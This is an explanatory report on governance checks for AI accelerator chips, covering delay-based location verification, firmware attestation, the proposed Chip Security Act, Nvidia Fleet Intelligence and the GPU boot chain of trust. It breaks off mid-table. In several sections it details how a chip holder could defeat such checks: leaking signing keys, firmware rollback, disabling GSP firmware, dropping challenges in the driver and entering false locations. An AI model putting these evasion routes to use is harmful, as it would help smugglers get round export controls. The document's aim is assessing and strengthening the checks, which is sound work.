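# Firmware and driver tampering against governance checks on AI chips

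## What the checks are meant to prove, and to whom

AI accelerators are processors for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best documented come from the US company Nvidia. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. The licence covers the sale but gives officials little way to check later whether the chips are still in the data centre they were ordered for.

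In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and that a "complicated and vast" supply chain had leaks.

Proposed governance checks use code to report or limit where or how people use AI chips. A check might show that a chip is in Japan, or that it runs the firmware its manufacturer released. The result goes to a verifier, a remote party that decides whether to accept it. The verifier may be the manufacturer, the exporter or a government office. The chip's holder controls the host, the server that houses the chip and sits between it and the verifier. A holder who dislikes the result can try to alter, replace or downgrade the software that produces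 it.

### How a delay-based location check works

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares three kinds of method for locating a chip. A chip with a GPS receiver can locate itself to within 3 to 100 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can feed the receiver false signals, and satellite reception inside a data centre is poor. Methods that use nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers are accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but they typically need an added antenna and depend on insecure public infrastructure. Methods that measure how long messages take to travel are the hardest of the three to fool. They are accurate only to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is often enough to tell one country from another.

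In its simplest form a delay-based check has four steps. A landmark server, in a place the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other device has and returns the result. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip. It then turns the elapsed time into a distance:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

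Here *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the fastest speed at which a signal could have travelled. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a landmark in Tokyo gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, whatever signed it was at most 500 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and get 750 kilometres, which is still too short to reach the Chinese mainland from Tokyo.

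The reply time gives only a maximum distance to the chip, because a holder or a congested network can slow a reply but nobody can make it travel faster than light. Added delay can therefore cause false alarms about chips that are where they should be, but it cannot make a distant chip appear closer.

To estimate a chip's location, and not just its maximum possible distance, a verifier has to assume something about normal network speeds. IAPS warns that a chip holder with access to dark fibre, meaning spare cable free of other traffic, can make those assumptions wrong. Partly for this reason, IAPS separates general geolocation, which still has unsolved problems, from the narrower task of showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. It considers the narrower check probably worth adding as soon as possible.

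Physics secures only the travel time. The signature ties that time to a particular accelerator, and code produces the signature. If altered firmware let the secret key out of a GPU in Shenzhen, a cheap server in Tokyo with a copy of the key could answer every challenge within a few milliseconds. The verifier would calculate the distance correctly but wrongly conclude that the GPU was near Tokyo. IAPS also describes a version in which the chip starts the exchange and includes the current time in its message, and treats the order as an implementation detail that may affect security. In that version, the verifier would have to trust the chip's clock as well as its key.

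IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years, probably with no new hardware on the chips. The low cost is much of its appeal, but the check would be in the part of the system that is easiest to change.

### The software on the way

A challenge and its reply pass through several layers of software. The table lists these layers, roughly in order from power-on outwards, and who can ordinarily change each one.

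| Layer | Where it runs | Part in a location check | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Inside the accelerator | Starts first and verifies the code that follows | Nobody, after manufacture |
| Microcontroller firmware | Small processors inside the accelerator | Can guard the key and sign the reply | The manufacturer, through signed updates |
| VBIOS | On the accelerator, from a memory chip on its board | Helps set up the GPU at power-on | The manufacturer; a holder can rewrite the memory chip, but the GPU should reject an unsigned image |
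| Driver | Host | Starts the accelerator and carries messages to and from it | The holder |
| Monitoring program | Host | Collects readings and contacts the verifier | The holder |
| Remote verifier | A server outside the holder's control | Sends the challenge, times the reply, accepts or rejects it | Whoever operates it |

The driver and the monitoring program (Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence includes one) are ordinary software on a machine that the holder administers, so the holder can edit them, replace them with other versions or uninstall them. A sound design uses both only to carry signed messages, which they can lose or delay but cannot forge. A design in which the monitoring program itself works out the location lacks this protection, because the holder can edit the program to report any location.

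Six terms describe how manufacturers try to keep control of the layers inside the accelerator. A hypothetical case makes them easier to follow. Suppose a manufacturer has released firmware version 7, which adds a location check that version 6 didn't have.

A *hash* is a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Changing even one byte of version 7 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A *digital signature* is a value that the manufacturer computes from the hash with a private key, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If a holder removes the location check from version 7, the old signature no longer matches the file, and the holder cannot make a new one without the manufacturer's private key.

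Under *secure boot*, the chip checks that signature at start-up and does not run the edited file. *Measured boot* lets the file run but records its hash, so a chip with only measured boot would start the edited version 7 and keep evidence that it did. *Attestation* sends that evidence to a verifier who can act on it. The chip signs the recorded hash together with a fresh random number from the verifier, and the verifier compares the hash with the manufacturer's list of expected values. The random number stops the chip's holder from replaying an earlier valid response. SPDM is the industry protocol for these exchanges.

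In a *rollback* attack, the holder loads version 6, an older firmware release without the location check. Secure boot accepts it because the manufacturer's signature is genuine. A verifier that receives an attestation can spot the old hash and reject it, and some chips have one-way fuses that block old versions. If neither safeguard is in place, the holder can remove the check without forging anything.

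IAPS classes location verification as a special kind of attestation, and a location check also depends on ordinary attestation. A timed reply shows where a key is, but a report on the firmware is needed to show whether the code that guards the key is the code the manufacturer wrote.

### An attacker who owns the machine

Most computer security protects an owner from outsiders. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that much of the technology needed for governance checks on AI chips is already in wide use. Google, for instance, remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But Google owns those chips and wants the check to be accurate. Export control is closer to another of the report's examples, multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's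 computer to prevent cheating. The player owns the computer and may want the check to miss the cheating.

A holder of smuggled accelerators is in the same position as the player, but with far more money at stake. The holder has administrator rights on the host and physical possession of the board, and can work without a deadline, keep the network unplugged, ruin a few units while learning, and try again after each update. If the weakness is in software that every unit of a model shares, a method that works on one may work on thousands. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these protections are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

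The holder of a chip gains if the check gives a false answer, which is what most people picture as tampering. It may be easier to stop the chip from reporting, because networks fail and boards break, and a verifier that hears nothing has to decide whether the cause is a fault or tampering. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious in itself. This is sensible if the verifier knows which chips should report, so IAPS recommends pairing location checks with a central registry of chips. The holder may also remove the check by running software that never contained it, and loses nothing by doing so if the accelerator computes as well as before.

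How much protection is enough depends on what the chip's holder fears. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. Roughly, a minimally adversarial holder has little reason to cheat and would spend little on it. A covertly adversarial holder, such as a cloud company that depends on future export licences, would cheat but has something to lose if discovered. An openly adversarial holder, such as the operator of a smuggled cluster in a country that admits no inspectors, no longer cares about being discovered.

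IAPS also thinks that even GPS and similar methods are probably secure enough for checking a chip holder who is very worried about being caught, such as an international company under strict supervision, but inadequate for one with a strong motive to cheat regardless. For hardware, CNAS says devices that show lasting marks of tampering could suffice if someone inspects them occasionally. Without inspections, nobody sees the marks, so the device has to resist tampering.

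A chip sold to a reputable buyer may reach a smuggler after two resales. The check may well stop working at that point, but the first buyer still has to explain where the chip went. A check that an openly adversarial holder can defeat may therefore still deter diversion, as long as the verifier notices that the chip has stopped reporting and someone has to account for it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

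No US statute yet requires such checks. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of the House introduced in May 2025 as H.R. 3447. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a further revised version to the annual defence bill.

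Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. The rule would cover data-centre accelerators outside the United States but not chips inside the country.

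The definition is broad. A chip security mechanism is "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and the text goes on to list what may count:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary considers reliable;
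- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

"Attestation" in the second item means a company's formal statement, not a chip signing its own measurements. An official who reads the bill beside an engineering document could easily confuse the two. Only the third item necessarily relies on code that a holder might tamper with. The Secretary could accept audits alone, or vary the mechanism by region and by party. But the blogger Rehman (2026) observes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, and a holder with notice can move things before the auditor arrives.

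The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. A ping-based check written to that minimum would be software or firmware on existing chips. A failed check would leave the accelerator running, so people would have to impose any consequence. The March committee version, as Rehman quotes it, called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Huizenga's version softens "includes" to "may include". Both versions first allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which is fair to an operator with a broken network card but also gives time to one who is faking the fault.

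The Secretary may keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but is not required to. Without that record, BIS would find it hard to distinguish a chip that had stopped reporting from one it had never known about. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the added work at BIS would require ten full-time employees and $12 million over 2026–2031, covering regulations, licence applications, unlicensed exporters and reports to Congress. With so few staff, BIS would probably rely on companies for most of the daily verification.

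The June text refers to "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms" but does not define "secure". Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary would have to assess how susceptible the various methods are to tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. The first assessment could arrive a year after the first checks became compulsory.

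The Act's route into law has been the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. The House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed five days later. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within the week. Those requirements may differ from the June wording, so anyone designing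 a check to meet the law should work from the text that Congress enacts.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in an interview published on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could implement chip tracking (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). "They never put anything in writing," Foster said, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

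This is one legislator's memory of unrecorded conversations. Foster wants the bill to pass, and the association has an interest in the opposite conclusion. Foster is probably right on the narrow point of feasibility. IAPS also judged a software-only location check feasible, and CNAS found most of the building blocks already on sale. But a company can truthfully say it could build a location check without claiming the check would withstand a determined holder. The association's more serious objection is that the checks are "untested", since export control depends on how a check performs against people trying to defeat it.

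Congressman Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. A holder who only stopped such a check from reporting would have an accelerator that could not connect, and so would have a much stronger reason to defeat the check itself.

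## Find out which processor runs the check

An accelerator server contains many processors. The chip's holder fully controls some of them and has very little control over others, so an assessor should start by finding out which one runs the check. On Nvidia hardware, the main places a check could run are an ordinary program on the host, the host driver, signed firmware on the GPU System Processor (GSP), and the root-of-trust processor, which on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP).

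| Where the check runs | Who can alter it | What it can observe | Network path | How it gets updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the host | The holder | Whatever the driver and the operating system report | The host's connection | The holder installs a new version |
| Host driver | The holder, who can rebuild much of it from published source code | Commands on their way to the GPU, and the replies | The host's connection | The holder installs a new driver release |
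| GSP firmware | Nvidia, which signs it; the holder chooses which signed release to install | The GPU's internal state, such as clock speeds and temperatures, and the commands that arrive from the driver | None of its own | New firmware comes with each driver release |
| Root-of-trust processor | Nobody can change its boot ROM; Nvidia signs the firmware that follows | Which firmware is starting, and how the GPU is configured | None of its own | The ROM never changes; later firmware comes in signed releases |

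The GSP's firmware is much harder to alter than the driver, because the GPU verifies Nvidia's signature before running it. But the holder can still influence which version runs. According to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the firmware comes with the driver as files that the installer puts on the host's disk. Nvidia therefore can't send a new check straight to chips it has already sold. It can publish a driver release that contains the check, and the holder decides whether to install it.

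The root of trust has the best protection of the four. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the GPU has power, runs independently of the host's processor, and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. But the root of trust is also the least flexible place for a check, because Nvidia cannot repair a mistake in the boot ROM of a chip it has shipped. Its main function is to start the GPU safely, so it is better placed to check which firmware is loading than what the GPU computes later.

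An assessor also has to ask where the check gets its information. The GSP has no satellite receiver and cannot observe the internet directly. Suppose signed GSP firmware got the server's internet address from the driver and put it in a signed report. The holder controls the driver, so the address could be false even though the signature was genuine. A delay-based location check avoids this problem because the landmark server does the timing and the GPU only has to sign a number.

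### How driver work moved onto the GPU

Ten years ago, nearly all of Nvidia's driver ran on the host. Much of it now runs on the GPU, so designers can put governance checks in code that the chip's holder cannot simply edit.

The GSP first appeared in Turing GPUs, according to an older Nvidia driver manual. Turing came out in 2018, followed by Ampere (2020), Hopper and Ada Lovelace (both 2022), Blackwell (2024) and Vera Rubin (2026).

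Nvidia began shipping GSP firmware with its Linux driver in 2021. That July, threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) examined the file and found a single 34-megabyte program with the same version number as the driver, large enough to take over a significant part of the driver's work. Nvidia's *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*, from driver release 470, says that only "a few select products" used the GSP by default, and the manual for release 550 still used that phrase. By release 575, the GSP firmware was the default on every GPU from Turing onwards.

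The core of the driver is the Resource Manager. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the Resource Manager now has two parts, CPU-RM on the host and GSP-RM on the GPU. GSP-RM initialises the GPU and handles management tasks. CPU-RM interacts with the host's operating system, supplies the firmware at start-up and passes commands to GSP-RM. Application libraries such as CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on GPUs, also run on the host.

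Nvidia says it made the move for performance, because code on the GPU can reach the hardware with less delay. That explanation doesn't suggest that Nvidia meant the GSP to resist tampering by the GPU's owner, but the move still put much code out of the owner's reach.

It also helped Nvidia publish part of the driver. In May 2022, with release 515, Nvidia released the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system with full privileges. Anyone may modify and rebuild these modules. They depend on the GSP, so they cannot run GPUs older than Turing. They connect the GSP firmware to the CUDA libraries, both of which remained closed. Publishing the modules did not give holders the source of GSP-RM or the means to sign a changed version.

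GSP-RM, the kernel modules and the libraries must all come from the same release, so a holder who keeps an old GSP-RM to avoid a new check must also keep the old modules and libraries. This may become inconvenient when new AI software needs a newer driver, but that can take years to happen.

Nvidia also offers proprietary kernel modules built from the same code. Armstrong (2024) announced in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that the open modules would become the default from release 560 and that Blackwell and Grace Hopper would require them. Grace Hopper pairs a Hopper GPU with Nvidia's own processor. According to Nvidia's current driver manual, the proprietary modules are available for Turing, Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper, but not for Blackwell or anything later.

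This difference matters because the proprietary modules can run with the GSP firmware turned off. Nvidia documents a driver setting that does this and moves the work back to the host. A check inside GSP-RM would then not run, even though nobody had altered a file or forged a signature. The operator might have an innocent reason for using the setting, since Nvidia lists slower start-up as a drawback of the open modules compared with this arrangement. Blackwell does not have this option because its only available modules need the GSP. It is less clear whether Hopper does, because the manual does not list the models that support the setting, so an assessor should test it on the exact product.

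### The host still carries the messages

Neither the GSP nor the FSP has a network connection. To answer a remote verifier, GSP firmware has to put its reply in memory that it shares with the driver. The driver passes the reply to a program on the host, which sends it over the network. A challenge from the verifier takes the same path in reverse.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the first part of this route. Confidential computing is a mode that protects a cloud customer's data from whoever runs the server. The driver puts commands for the GSP in one queue, and the GSP puts its responses in another. The researchers treat the connection as an "untrusted medium" that an attacker on the host can read and interfere with, and conclude that everything sent over it needs encryption. They intercepted these commands and recorded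 the GSP's responses. They also found that the queues' headers, which describe the messages but not their contents, were readable in unprotected memory.

The attacker in the study controls the server but not the customer's protected virtual machine, where the driver runs. The holder of an export-controlled chip usually controls the driver too, and can read, drop or delay any message that passes through it. The holder cannot forge a signed reply as long as the GPU's key stays secret.

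However, the holder could modify the driver to drop only the location challenges and pass on every command needed for training a model, so the accelerator would keep working at full speed. Moving a check from the host to the GSP therefore makes false answers much harder to produce but does little to stop the holder from blocking the challenges.

Some servers can be monitored without relying on the host's operating system. They have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets staff monitor and restart the machine even when the operating system has failed. Nvidia states in the design principles for NICo, its software for managing data-centre machines, that "the machine is untrustworthy" and requires all monitoring to go through such outside channels. This suits a cloud company that rents whole servers to strangers, because the company keeps control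 of the management network. It helps an export-control office much less, because the chips' holder usually runs the management controller and its network as well as the host.

### Nvidia Fleet Intelligence, a check that runs on the host

Nvidia already offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that reports on GPUs remotely and is free to the owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia first announced the service as opt-in software that customers install themselves, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

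The customer installs an agent, a small monitoring program, on each server. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under a licence that allows modification. The agent is read-only, so it can collect information but cannot change the GPU's settings or stop it from working. If a check fails, an alert appears on a dashboard and the GPU keeps running.

Most of the agent's information passes through software on the host. Nvidia's *Architecture* traces it from the GPU to the driver, then through two Nvidia management tools to the agent. The agent also collects information about the processor, disks and network from the operating system. The holder could change the readings at any stage after they leave the GPU.

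The integrity check works differently, because it begins with a signature made on the GPU. Nvidia's *Introduction* to Corelib, one of the libraries involved, says that it uses the SPDM protocol to communicate directly with the GPU's firmware. At launch, Nvidia described the steps as follows:

1. The agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed with a key that Nvidia's root of trust vouches for.
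2. It sends this evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service.
3. The service compares the evidence with the reference manifest that Nvidia produced when it built the VBIOS.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which displays the result to the customer.

The agent only relays the signed evidence, so even a compromised agent could not turn a failed measurement into a pass, as long as the GPU's key was safe and Nvidia's service did the comparison.

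The check runs once a day or on demand. According to Nvidia's *Configuration*, the operator can choose another interval of at least five minutes or turn attestation off. The operator can also unenrol the server, after which the agent sends nothing more to Nvidia. These options are reasonable in a product that helps companies look after their own machines, but in a governance check each would have to count as a missed report.

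Coverage depends on the generation of GPU. Fleet Intelligence supported Hopper and later GPUs at launch, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record that version 1.4 added Ampere and Ada Lovelace. But monitoring a GPU does not mean attesting it:

| Generation | Can the driver run without GSP firmware? | Does Fleet Intelligence monitor it? | Does Fleet Intelligence attest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
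| Turing | Yes, with proprietary modules | No | No |
| Ampere, Ada Lovelace | Yes, with proprietary modules | Yes | No |
| Hopper | Possibly, with proprietary modules; Grace Hopper needs the open ones | Yes | No |
| Blackwell, Vera Rubin | No | Yes | Yes |

For a Hopper GPU such as the H100, Fleet Intelligence shows only what software on the host has reported. Hopper GPUs can produce signed attestations in confidential-computing mode, but in its installation guide Nvidia limits the agent's attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs on systems that are not in that mode. An official who wanted signed reports from the Hopper chips already abroad would need a different tool.

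### Where the displayed location comes from

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that the software can detect the processors' physical location, although Nvidia's documentation describes a weaker capability. The article also said that the software might deter smuggling, but that making it optional could limit this effect.

Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones", each meant to represent a region or a data centre. In an early version, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator created the zones and assigned machines to them by hand on the dashboard. Version 1.4.1 moved this task to the agent. The release notes say the agent does it "automatically", which could give the impression that it works out where the server is.

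In Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the compute zone is optional text that the operator supplies when enrolling the machine. The agent stores the text on the host and sends it to Nvidia's service. The operator can later replace or clear it, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". If a machine is in the wrong zone, Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* tells the operator to edit the agent's configuration.

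An administrator also enters the zone's location. Nvidia's *Update compute zone* documents how to set its city, country, latitude and longitude. An operator could name a zone "Osaka", give it Osaka's coordinates and enrol servers in Shenzhen under it. The documented process includes no measurement that would contradict the operator's entry.

Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* shows that the service also keeps a location and a public internet address for each machine, but it does not explain where the location comes from. The service may copy it from the compute zone or look it up from the internet address. A lookup would not depend on the name the operator typed, so it might catch a careless false declaration. But it would find where the traffic joined the public internet, which might not be where the GPU is, because the agent can send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server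 that may be in another country.

Nvidia has some of the parts for a better location check, since on Blackwell the service can obtain a fresh signed response from a GPU. To turn this into a delay-based check, Nvidia would need landmark servers in known places and a way to time the response precisely. None of the documentation describes either. Nvidia would also have to measure how long the GPU takes to produce a signature and how much that time varies, because every extra millisecond adds at least 100 kilometres to the GPU's maximum possible distance from a landmark server.

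### Which parts of the report the GPU has signed

The inventory report shows evidence from the GPU alongside statements from the operator, and the two look much alike. A reader can tell them apart using the fields listed in Nvidia's *Get inventory report*.

The GPU's signed evidence can only show whether the signature was valid, the random number matched, the GPU's certificate was still in force, and the measurements matched the VBIOS manifest. If all four checks pass, a genuine Nvidia GPU reported the expected measurements in response to a recent request. The results don't show where the GPU was.

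This protection does not cover the compute zone, the machine's name, its internet addresses, the operating-system version, the number of GPUs, or the readings of power use and temperature. The agent logs in to Nvidia's service with a token, so Nvidia can tell which customer's account sent the data, but a modified agent with a valid token could send any values. Someone using the report to count chips should therefore count the distinct GPU identities that passed attestation and ignore the reported number of GPUs.

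Nvidia's *attestation* (2026), which documents the agent's code, shows that the agent sends the driver version as plain text alongside the GPU's evidence. The inventory report lists a comparison with the VBIOS manifest but no equivalent for the driver, and GSP-RM is part of the driver release, not the VBIOS. Before relying on a check inside GSP-RM, an assessor should ask Nvidia whether the signed measurements cover that firmware. If they do not, a GPU could pass attestation while running a GSP-RM release that predates the check.

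Software that reads these reports should examine the detailed results as well as the status label, which is too brief to use alone. The label can be "Verified", "Unverified", "Degraded", "Pending", "Unsupported" or "Unknown", and only "Verified" indicates a pass. Nvidia's sample report combines "Verified" with an overall attestation result of "false", though these values are presumably placeholders. Since version 1.9, Nvidia has called the "integrity check" a "verification check", so reports from different dates may use different names for the same field.

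The report is more helpful about machines that have disappeared. When an operator removes a machine from the service, or the service automatically removes one that has been offline too long, inventory reports still list it with its removal date. An exporter could compare those dates with its sales records and ask the customer what happened. But a machine that nobody enrolled has no such entry, so the exporter would still need a separate registry of chips.

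Since version 1.5, operators have also been able to ask Nvidia to sign the whole report. The signature lets an exporter or government office that receives the report confirm that nobody has edited it since the service produced it. But the information could already have been false when it reached Nvidia. If the servers were in Shenzhen but the operator had assigned them to the "Osaka" zone, Nvidia would sign a report that placed them in Osaka.

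## Trace the signatures from power-on to running firmware

A location check inside GSP-RM is only as reliable as the code that verified GSP-RM before it ran. Another program had to verify that code, and so on back to one that nobody can change, in a sequence called the chain of trust. An assessor who traces this chain on a particular GPU should be able to identify what verified each program and which key it used.

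Much of the public detail comes from documents that Linux developers wrote for people working on Nova, a new open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs. The documents focus on what the driver has to do, so they give little detail about what happens inside the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by IBM and Ohio State University researchers, fills some gaps using messages intercepted from the driver as it started an H100, but reports that the roles of the GPU's security processors are still largely undocumented.

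### Falcon processors and their three security levels

Nvidia GPUs contain several small processors called Falcons. The Linux kernel documentation page *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes them as handling start-up, power management and security tasks. An Ampere GPU has one in the GSP, one in a security engine called SEC2 and one in the power management unit (PMU), among others.

Each Falcon has its own small memories for instructions and data. To start a program, the driver resets the Falcon and gives it the program's address in the server's memory, and the Falcon copies the program in. The chip's holder controls the server's memory and could have put anything there, so the GPU needs a way to check that a program came from Nvidia.

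A Falcon program runs at one of three levels:

| Level | Access | What verifies and loads the program |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy Secure (HS) | Almost everything on the chip | The Falcon's own boot ROM |
| Light Secure (LS) | Less | A program already running in Heavy Secure mode |
| Non-secure (NS) | Least | Usually a program already running in Heavy Secure mode |

The boot ROM is code that Nvidia builds into the silicon. The driver can load a Heavy Secure program onto a Falcon, but the program runs only if the boot ROM accepts its signature. The driver normally can't load Light Secure programs.

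Nvidia applies this rule to its own firmware too. On Ampere, the SEC2 engine needs its regular software after GSP-RM has started. That software is Light Secure, so the driver can't load it, and neither can GSP-RM, which is itself only Light Secure. The GSP therefore pauses GSP-RM, runs a Heavy Secure program that loads the SEC2 software, and then resumes GSP-RM.

A location check added to GSP-RM would therefore run one level below the most trusted code on an Ampere GPU. Any Heavy Secure program can reach almost everything on the chip, so a serious bug in one could expose the check even if GSP-RM had no bugs. The host could also try to load an older Heavy Secure program with a known bug. Nvidia would have to block this form of rollback with fuse versions or some other limit.

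### The Ampere chain

An Ampere GPU goes through four main steps before GSP-RM is running. The first two involve FWSEC, a Heavy Secure program stored in the VBIOS and described in the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*.

1. After a reset, FWSEC runs on the GSP. It verifies firmware for other small processors, including the PMU, and loads it. This is complete before the driver loads.
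2. The driver runs FWSEC again, with a command that sets aside a write-protected region of the GPU's memory. Only Heavy Secure code can do this.
3. The driver gives the SEC2 engine a program called Booter. SEC2's boot ROM verifies Booter's signature and starts it in Heavy Secure mode.
4. Booter verifies GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP in Light Secure mode.

Suppose a holder edits GSP-RM to remove a location check. The signature no longer matches, so Booter doesn't start the file. The holder could also edit Booter to skip the signature check, but SEC2's boot ROM would then reject Booter. To get further by editing alone, the holder would have to change the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon.

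The driver supplies the files and decides when each step happens, but it doesn't determine whether firmware is accepted. Firmware is accepted only if it has a valid signature made with a private key that Nvidia holds. The kernel documentation gives the signature type for FWSEC, RSA with a 3,072-bit key, but not for Booter or GSP-RM. It also doesn't identify the public keys that the boot ROM and Booter use.

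Even a perfect chain of signatures can't ensure that the holder uses GSP-RM. Nvidia's proprietary kernel modules can run Ampere GPUs with the GSP firmware turned off, so the holder may be able to avoid a check in GSP-RM without modifying a signed file.

### The Hopper and Blackwell chain

Hopper replaced this arrangement with one built around the FSP. The driver has less to do, and most of the decisions take place inside the GPU:

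1. The FSP starts from its boot ROM, which verifies the rest of the FSP's firmware.
2. The driver waits for the FSP to finish, then sends it a "Chain of Trust" message. This gives the location in the server's memory of an image called the FMC, together with a hash, a public key, a signature and start-up settings for the GSP.
3. The FSP copies the FMC into the GPU, verifies its signature and starts it.
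4. The FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.

The FSP then reports success or an error to the driver. Linux kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls it "First Mutable Code". The second name is more informative because the FMC is the first program on the GSP that Nvidia can replace after manufacture. Nvidia ships both the FMC and GSP-RM with the driver.

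In the last two steps, it matters that copying comes before verifying. If the FSP verified the FMC in the server's memory and copied it afterwards, a holder could swap in a different file between the two operations. Copying first prevents this because the host can no longer change what the FSP is verifying. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* gives the safe order for both images, but an evaluator with access to Nvidia's firmware should confirm it, since the researchers could not observe the inside of the GPU directly.

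Some boards have an additional security chip, the external root of trust, which starts before the FSP. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum about the H100's security processors, an Nvidia engineer explained that both this chip and the FSP's boot ROM authenticate the FSP's firmware. An attacker trying to replace that firmware would have to get past both. But the engineer said only some products have the external chip, so an assessor would need to ask about the exact board.

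The chains compare as follows:

| Generation | Program | What verifies it | What Nvidia has made public about the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | FWSEC | The boot ROM on the GSP's Falcon | RSA-3072 signature |
| Ampere | Booter | The boot ROM on SEC2 | An Nvidia signature, with few details |
| Ampere | GSP-RM | Booter | An Nvidia signature, with few details |
| Hopper, Blackwell | FSP firmware | The FSP's boot ROM, and the external root of trust if there is one | Few details |
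| Hopper, Blackwell | FMC | The FSP | The public key arrives in the boot message; the algorithm depends on the chip |
| Hopper, Blackwell | GSP-RM | The FMC | An Nvidia signature, with few details |

Blackwell may have another way to start the GSP. The kernel documentation says SEC2 plays no part in starting GSP-RM on either Hopper or Blackwell. However, the IBM and Ohio State researchers found code in Nvidia's driver suggesting that from Blackwell onwards the GSP can also start through SEC2, by a similar process. The two accounts may concern different products. If both routes work on one chip, an evaluator would need to examine the verifying code in both, because an attacker needs a flaw in only one.

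All of this verification takes place when a program loads, so a correctly signed GSP-RM would be little use if the holder could alter it in memory afterward. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware mechanisms prevent changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, but it doesn't describe them in enough detail for an outsider to assess them.

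### What the sizes of the signatures show

The kernel documentation describes the key and signature in the boot message as "RSA-3K" for both Hopper and Blackwell. Measurements by Tabi (2026), an Nvidia engineer, show that this can't be right for every chip. In a message to other Linux developers on 3 June 2026, Tabi listed the sizes found in the firmware files:

| Chip | Generation | Signature | Public key | Algorithm that fits |
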